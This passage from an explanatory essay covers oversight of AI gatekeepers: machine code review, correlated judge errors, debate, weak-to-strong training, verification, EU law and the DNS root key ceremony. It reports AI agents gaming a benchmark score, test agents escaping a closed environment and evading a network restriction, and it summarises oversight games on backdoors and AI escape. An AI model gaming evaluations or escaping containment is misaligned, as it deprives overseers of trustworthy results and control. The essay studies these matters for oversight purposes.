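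The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why, so a hostile machine gains nothing by making its proof longer or more persuasive. People still have to read the statement at the top, with its definitions, and make sure it matches what they wanted to prove.

Judging whether a large code change hides a flaw is much harder. A strong machine can prove to a weak judge that a flaw exists by producing an input that crashes the program, which the judge can then run. But a gatekeeper who wants to merge the change needs to know that it has no flaw, and there is normally no equally simple way to show this, because the judge would have to rule out every input and every interaction with the rest of the code.

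*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models could read the whole codebase but got no hint about the flaw, and a finding counted only if it explained the cause. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the weakest found 32.5%. One flaw was in Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in isolation. After the change, one part of the software expected a different kind of index number for a table, but another part still sent the old kind. A reviewer could find the mismatch only by reading code that the change hadn't touched.

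In 68% of the misses, the model reported the wrong problem in a file that contained the vulnerability. A maintainer could fix that problem, feel reassured, and merge the code with the vulnerability still in it.

### Machine reviewers that filter, flag or approve

The harm from a machine reviewer's mistakes depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer flags eight of the harmful ones and 90 good ones. If it can only flag changes, maintainers examine those 98 closely and review the other 902 as usual, so they may still catch the two harmful ones it missed. If it can approve whatever it doesn't flag, the project accepts those two without anyone reading them. If it can discard whatever it flags, the project loses 90 good changes, and its maintainers may never know.

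Flagging is the safest of these arrangements, and there is good evidence that it would help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and people found the other half later. In its top five comments, the best machine reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. It found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

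The same study gives reasons to be careful about letting the software approve changes alone. AI reviewers did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs whose cause lay elsewhere in the code. Their scores dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private repositories, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. Some relied on a misleading description of the change. Yang, He and colleagues also cite an experiment in which machine-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. But the best score had risen from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, so any list of what these reviewers can't do will soon be out of date.

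### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A project might add a second machine reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful items, and an item gets in only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful items get in (10% × 10%). If they miss exactly the same items, 10% get in and the second reviewer catches nothing extra. In general, the share of harmful items that gets in is m² + φ × m × (1 − m), where m is each reviewer's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses.

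Researchers have measured such correlations among AI judges, but for errors in general, not missed harm specifically. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten models comparing pairs of answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.391 among nine models on another task.

| Correlation between the two reviewers' misses | Harmful items that get past both, out of 1,000 |
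|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 (as in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 29 |
| 0.39 (as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 45 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 100 |

The second reviewer is still worth having in the middle rows, since a single reviewer would let 100 items through. But a project that assumed the reviewers' mistakes were independent would expect only a quarter to a third of the harm it actually got. The rule also refuses more good items. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them and those mistakes are independent, the two together refuse almost 10%.

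Larger panels have the same problem. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where φ is the correlation between judges. The panel of ten was worth about 3.5 votes, even when unanimous, and the panel of nine was worth 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise a panel above 1 ÷ φ votes, which is about 2.6 for the panel of nine, where φ is 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if the judges were independent.

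Similarly, all eight models in the vulnerability test missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one flaw, on average, would have escaped them all, even if half the models had been as bad as the weakest. Some of the 23 may be hard for any reviewer, human or machine, but a project that relied on the models together would still be exposed to them.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. *Great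 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, machine reviewers will make fewer mistakes but will be less likely to catch the ones other reviewers miss.

A machine reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the machine it reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge passed wrong answers that matched its own, especially from models by the same company. It also marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself, so it underrated models better than itself. A project that uses one company's model both to write code and to review it should therefore expect some mistakes to pass review because the writer and reviewer share them.

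Part of the trouble may come from the rule that people wrote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of machine judge and found that both kinds made many of the same mistakes. The possible causes it lists include that both read rules too literally and that the rules leave some conventions unstated. If those are the causes, rewriting the rule would help more than adding a third judge.

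Giving less weight to judges that tend to err together can improve a panel. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) did this with three judges and beat a simple majority vote. A different kind of check may help more. One system described in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* uses a logic solver whenever five models split three to two, which is when one more vote can change the result. This can't catch a mistake that all five models make. For code, a project can also run tests, or ask a maintainer to read some of the changes that every machine approved.

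### Debate before a weaker judge

If machine reviewers are no more capable than the systems they check, it is still unclear how anyone could supervise a system that outperforms all the reviewers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls this the problem of scalable oversight. In an early experiment reported in the paper, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. They did better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it.

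In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks one. The hope is that lying is harder when a rival can point out the lie, so the judge only has to settle the points on which the debaters disagree. The main worry is that a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, or that a long chain of plausible steps can hide a bad one that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find.

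Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is closer to how people use AI, since they typically see one model's answer. It also notes that in earlier experiments with people, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to enforce oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They rated each model separately in each role, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard rated E_G has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)) chance of beating a Houdini rated E_H. That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the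 Houdini is 400 points ahead.

Next, they compared each model's ratings in the games with its general ability, measured by its Elo score on a public website where people vote for the better of two answers. They modeled the relationship as a line that is flat while a system is too weak to play, rises as ability increases, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general Elo score is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

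| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two debaters have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault inserted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate's result is weaker than the table suggests, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Encouragingly, judges in Debate got better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

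These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. A trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that real failures could compound. Their backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and the models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to.

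All the players in those games were machines. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that few people know well, and each had one true and one false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant instead of two debaters, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

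A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers is still a poor gatekeeper. Part of the improvement may also come from the debate group's low starting point, which was worse than guessing. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussion could make groups less accurate. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority gave up its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

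Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that drop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when to expect a gain. In that paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but in those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

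Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A project could easily apply this by having one machine propose a change and another look for faults in it, and requiring the critic to supply an input that triggers each fault. The maintainer could then run these inputs, which is a better basis for a decision than reading two well-written arguments.

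### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce good behaviour in a model that its supervisors can't fully check. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, with some mistakes. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model can outperform the weak one if the labels mainly draw out abilities it already has, but it ends up no better if it copies the mistakes.

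Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores this by the share of the performance gap recovered, (S − W) ÷ (C − W), where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 65% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, training on the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap.

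In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The team then tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

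The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On code, one ran the programs and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, and Anthropic concludes that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

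Calculating the score requires an answer key, which the researchers had and the agents didn't. No one has that key for a system that outperforms every available judge, so no one can calculate how much of the gap the training recovered. Results on small models are evidence that a method can work, but a gatekeeper using it on such a system would have to trust it without being able to score the result.

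### Limits that work whatever the machine intends

Supervisors can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works and look for signs of what it intends. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. That strengthens the case for safeguards that don't depend on knowing a machine's intentions.

The simplest safeguard is to give a program only the access its task requires. Most programs run with all the permissions of the person who starts them, so an agent that is supposed to rename holiday photographs can also read the owner's tax returns and send them to a stranger. Under capability-based security, a program can use a file or a network connection only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. An agent with a token for only the photo folder could ruin the photographs, but it couldn't read the tax returns or contact anyone. If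 the owner has a copy of the folder, the photographs are easy to restore.

Narrow permissions don't help when the task needs dangerous access. An agent whose job is to merge code can merge bad code. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as when an agent is allowed to both read private messages and post in public. And the software that enforces the limits can have flaws, as OpenAI learned when its test agents got out of their closed environment.

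In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that most techniques for building secure computers date from the 1960s and 1970s. They see adoption as the obstacle, because companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on foundations that nobody can make secure. They propose growing secure systems inside the existing ones, as personal computers grew up beside mainframes. Their examples include CHERI, a processor design that enforces access permissions in hardware, and seL4, a small operating-system core. None of their examples had been widely adopted when they wrote.

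Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python remove a large class of flaws. In C, a missing size check like the one in the earlier image-library example can let an attacker overwrite memory, but in a memory-safe language the same mistake normally stops the program with an error. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety problems. If a project switches to a memory-safe language, its reviewers, human or machine, therefore no longer have to spot most of these problems.

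Switching means rewriting old code, though, which is a big job for a project the size of curl. Most of these languages also let programmers turn the protection off for some sections, which reviewers then have to read with special care. Memory safety also doesn't prevent harm that involves no memory error, such as a program sending a payment to the wrong account or a copy of every password to an attacker.

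### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification applies mathematical proof to code. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a machine then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a program called a kernel checks the proof. Ordinary code changes come with no such proof. With one, a maintainer could accept code from a machine they didn't trust at all.

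In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4. The proof took about 20 years of combined work and ran to some 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of C code. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that work, and nobody would have to trust them, because the proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to a machine's proof as to a person's.

The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code all worked properly, so the proof covered less than the phrase "proven correct" suggests. Later work removed some of these assumptions. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to do things. A proof that uses an idealized model of the processor, with no timing, cannot rule out such a leak.

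A specification can also be wrong. Suppose a project asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The project must add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice because people know what sorting is, but omissions in a specification for a payment system or a web browser can be much harder to notice.

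No kernel can check whether a specification matches what people wanted, so someone has to read it. That may take a while, since the main specification for seL4 was nearly 5,000 lines long. Reviewers can make the job easier by breaking the program in ways that matter and checking that the proof fails. If a version that leaks passwords still passes, the specification is missing something. Two teams can also write specifications separately and compare them. A machine can help find gaps, but if the same machine wrote the specification, the code and the tests, the same misinterpretation could appear in all three.

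Many gates have standards that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a joke is contemptuous or whether a new feature suits a project's design. A project can still prove narrower things, such as that an image reader never opens a network connection, so that its maintainers can spend their time on the rest.

### Standards, samples and disputes

Even with good machine reviewers, people have to choose the standard, as they do with a spam filter. They decide how many good changes to refuse to stop one bad one, which properties are worth proving, and which permissions an agent may hold. A machine can estimate the consequences of each choice, but the people affected may weigh those consequences differently.

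People can also sample the machine's decisions. Suppose the machine approves 10,000 changes, and maintainers carefully read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved changes were harmful, because if 1% were, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of including none. That still allows for almost 100 harmful changes, and it assumes that the maintainers would recognise a harmful change when they read it. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 changes.

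A person who checked only the cases on which machine reviewers disagree would miss the mistakes the machines share, as with Lena's joke. In the nine-judge study, all the judges were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51. If these had been simple decisions to accept or refuse, about 15% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

When machines do disagree, or an author objects to a refusal, a person can settle the dispute using evidence from the machines that the person can test. Some disputes are about facts, such as whether an input crashes the program, which the person can check by running the program on that input. Others arise because the rule is unclear or doesn't cover the case. A maintainer who settles that kind of dispute should also rewrite the rule, or the reviewers will keep making the same decision in every similar case.

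## What can law and institutions keep in human hands?

Reading samples of a machine's decisions and hearing disputes about them costs money, and a company may do neither without outside pressure. Lawmakers have tried to apply that pressure by requiring human oversight. The European Union has gone furthest, with three provisions that differ in what they require people to do.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

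Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
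- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

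Together, these articles require effective oversight, since an overseer who lacked training or authority wouldn't satisfy them. They cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The powers to override and stop the system give the overseer causal power, and understanding the system and its output gives epistemic access. The articles do less for self-control, because a person can know about automation bias and still click "approve" on the sixtieth request. They also set no minimum share of the system's mistakes that overseers must catch, and a deployer doesn't have to show what share they do catch. It could therefore train its staff, install a good stop button and still get results like those in Anthropic's test, where most people approved the dangerous command. Some firms do less than that. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked for evidence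 of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

### Few gates, and later dates

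Most of the Internet's gates fall outside Article 14. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* summarises the eight areas on the main list of high-risk uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Spam filters, content moderation and the review of open-source code aren't among them.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. The Act's list therefore generally excludes network defence software, such as a program that disconnects hacked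 servers in a data centre.

The duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14.

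Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a company launches a system for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies without complying until it significantly changes the design. The company might put off improving the controls for overseers, because a big enough improvement would bring the system under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

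### When a decision is "solely" automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

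Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018 says a company can't avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm" on every case, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to accept or refuse a customer.

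These rulings mean a company can't satisfy Article 22 by giving a person a nominal role in the decision. But the test is whether the person had real influence, and someone with real influence can still be wrong most of the time. The article also doesn't cover decisions with small effects, so it is unlikely to help someone who fails a CAPTCHA or finds a newsletter in the junk folder.

Lawmakers are also revising the rule. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow automated decisions in more cases, with safeguards, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. In the EU, proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act's postponement took effect in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

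### Complaints to a platform

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, except small ones. For at least six months after removing a post, reducing its visibility or suspending an account, a platform must let the user complain electronically and for free. People can also complain if they reported a post and the platform left it up. The platform must handle complaints diligently and reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

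So software can remove Lena's joke automatically, and she gains a right to human involvement only when she complains. Article 20 doesn't specify how much of the work a person must then do. Software could draft the answer to every complaint while one employee supervises thousands of them. Lena has a good argument under Article 20 that someone should read the joke and think about it, but no guarantee that anyone will.

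| Provision | Who must act | What it requires of people | Does the duty apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider designs the controls and the deployer assigns the overseers | Oversight that works, but with no measure of success | No, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision | Real influence over the decision, or human intervention on request | Yes |
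| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform | Qualified supervision of decisions on complaints | Yes |

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

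To see the second problem, suppose a welfare office wants software that flags people for fraud. Critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The office promises that a caseworker will check every flag, which satisfies the law and most of the critics, and it buys the software. The caseworker has four minutes per case and almost always agrees with the software. When a family wrongly loses its income, the office blames the caseworker, and the vendor points out that its product only made recommendations. Without the promise of oversight, the office might have had to show that the software was accurate enough to use.

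Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises how Green applied the first point to Gmail. People who review banned accounts have many cases and little time, and they may not be good at this sort of judgement anyway.

The research on approval requests and on human-AI pairs supports Green's first claim, at least for people who watch a stream of machine decisions and must spot the bad ones unaided. His second is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule. Green's criticism also seems to apply less to complaints. A caseworker checking flags doesn't know which ones are wrong, but a person who complains says what the mistake is and may have evidence. Platforms do reverse a substantial share of the decisions that users contest. On this reasoning, the criticism applies less to Article 20 of the Digital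 Services Act than to Article 14 of the AI Act, though Article 20 does nothing for people who never complain.

### Three replies

Governments could keep the overseers but require proof that they help. Before adopting the fraud software, the welfare office could take several hundred old cases with known outcomes and compare how well caseworkers, the software, and the two together decide them. If caseworkers with the software did no better than the software alone, the office couldn't use their presence to excuse the software's mistakes. This proposal accepts Green's first claim and tries to fix the problem it describes. The test works only where someone knows the right answers, and the office would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model. Caseworkers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they do in their daily work.

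Green would go further and require whoever wants to automate a decision to justify doing so. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public would then have to review and approve that case democratically before the agency could use the algorithm. This would stop an agency from treating oversight as a cure for a bad system. It could also delay a good system, which matters if the caseworkers that system would replace make more mistakes. The proposal is also hard to apply to private gatekeepers such as Facebook, which has users and shareholders but no electorate to approve the case.

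Green's argument doesn't apply to one reason for keeping people involved, which is that they can handle emergencies. In *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) give this as their main reason for recommending that people stay at the centre of automated legal systems. They point out that an attacker can halt a largely automated court unless it has backups that let it return to working without the software. People are useful in such an emergency even if they never catch a mistake by the machine, provided they still know how to do the work.

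The third reply is to make the company pay for the harm and let it choose how to prevent it. Suppose a platform wrongly closes 10,000 accounts a year, costing each owner €300 on average. A review team would cost €500,000 and halve the mistakes, saving users €1.5 million. A platform that had to compensate every owner would hire the team. If only 2% of owners claimed, the team would save the platform €30,000, so the platform wouldn't hire it. At least a third of the owners would have to claim before the team paid for itself. Liability therefore works best where victims know that they have been harmed, can prove it, and have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile, and a lost newsletter meets none of these conditions.

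I would combine these by gate, if only because each fails in a different place.

Testing works well for decisions that someone can eventually confirm were right or wrong, such as fraud checks. Prior justification works well for public bodies, and liability for large losses that the victim can see.

### Who may stop what

In 2026, governments and AI companies also tried to strengthen oversight of the companies that build the most capable models. The easiest way to compare these arrangements is by who has the power to stop something.

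| Arrangement | Who may stop something | What they may stop | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement | The European Commission | Sale of a model or system in the EU | Powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | The company, unless its contract with them says otherwise | Training or release | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged them in September |
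| California's frontier AI law | Nobody directly; the state can seek fines | Nothing directly | In force since 1 January |
| White House accord | The company | Whatever its own controls cover | Six companies signed on 29 September |
| Company pauses | The company | Its own training, testing and releases | OpenAI announced pauses in August and September |

Only the first row describes a legal power for an outsider to stop anything. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that power applies to the most advanced models from August 2026. The Commission can fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office can also withdraw or recall certain AI systems, but when a national authority asks it to act on one, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That may be fast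 enough for a product with a persistent flaw, but it is too slow to help during an attack.

Outside evaluators could learn of trouble much sooner if they worked inside AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators there could read internal logs and question the staff who answer alerts. But access doesn't give them a veto, and they may hesitate to criticise a company that can end the arrangement.

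Lawmakers have tried to make such checks compulsory. A 2024 California bill would have required yearly independent audits of the largest models and the ability to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The law he signed in September 2025 is milder and, as signed, doesn't require audits. Large developers must instead publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents to the state.

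New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that compulsory audits can achieve little. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool, so the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking it. The law also doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

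Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under a White House accord, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump named Jay Clayton in October to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment alone gives him no legal power to halt a company's work.

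Companies can stop their own systems faster than anyone else can. After one of its agents got around a network restriction in September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, apart from some exempted work. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI decides when that is, and each week of waiting costs it money and may let competitors catch up. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these companies have ample causal power, but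 their intentions are in doubt.

### When an agent causes the harm

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that something else caused it.

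Deciding which company should pay is harder. In the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent safe alone. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

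Amina's case shows how a user can be left with a small loss that none of these parties covers. Her agent stayed within the limits she had signed but bought a €180 ticket to the wrong city. The railway can say that she authorised the purchase, so the contract probably binds her. EU law lets people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but passenger transport is an exception. She might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, or against whoever ran the misleading web page, if she can find them, but she will probably buy another ticket rather than pursue a claim for €180.

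The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps with more serious harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and in technically complex cases a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as Amina's. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer maintainer who misses a flaw isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the same code into a product it sells can be.

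### The root key ceremony

The arrangements so far depend on people judging well, or on someone paying when they don't. By contrast, the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, gives a few people real power as gatekeepers without requiring them to be better than a machine at anything. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists where to find the servers for .org, .com and every other ending. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered an answer on the way, and each signature relies on a key that someone higher up has signed. The chain ends at one master key, the root key signing key.

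ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, keeps copies of the master key in special devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. The devices are designed to destroy the key if someone tampers with them. About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites and use the master key to sign working keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, uses those keys for the next three months.

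| Who | What they hold | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator, from ICANN's staff | The script for the ceremony | To continue |
| Two safe controllers, from ICANN's staff | The combination to one safe each: one safe contains the device, the other the deposit boxes | To open their safe |
| Crypto officers, seven volunteers per site | The metal key to a deposit box with a credential for the device | To unlock the box |
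| Verisign's representative | The fingerprint of the file of working keys | To confirm that the file is the right one |
| Recovery key share holders, seven other volunteers | A part of the secret that unlocks the backups | To bring their part if ICANN ever needs it |
| Witnesses, auditors and the online audience | Nothing | Nothing, but they can object publicly |

Activating the device needs credentials from at least three of the seven crypto officers, so any five officers can prevent it by withholding theirs. Recovering the key from the backups takes five of the seven share holders, so any three can prevent that. In general, if an action needs k of n people, any n − k + 1 of them can block it.

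The threshold balances the risk that officers are dishonest against the risk that they are unavailable. Suppose each of seven officers has a 20% chance of being unavailable and a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

| Officers needed | Chance that too few are available | Chance that enough are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.0006% |
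| 7 | 79% | Practically zero |

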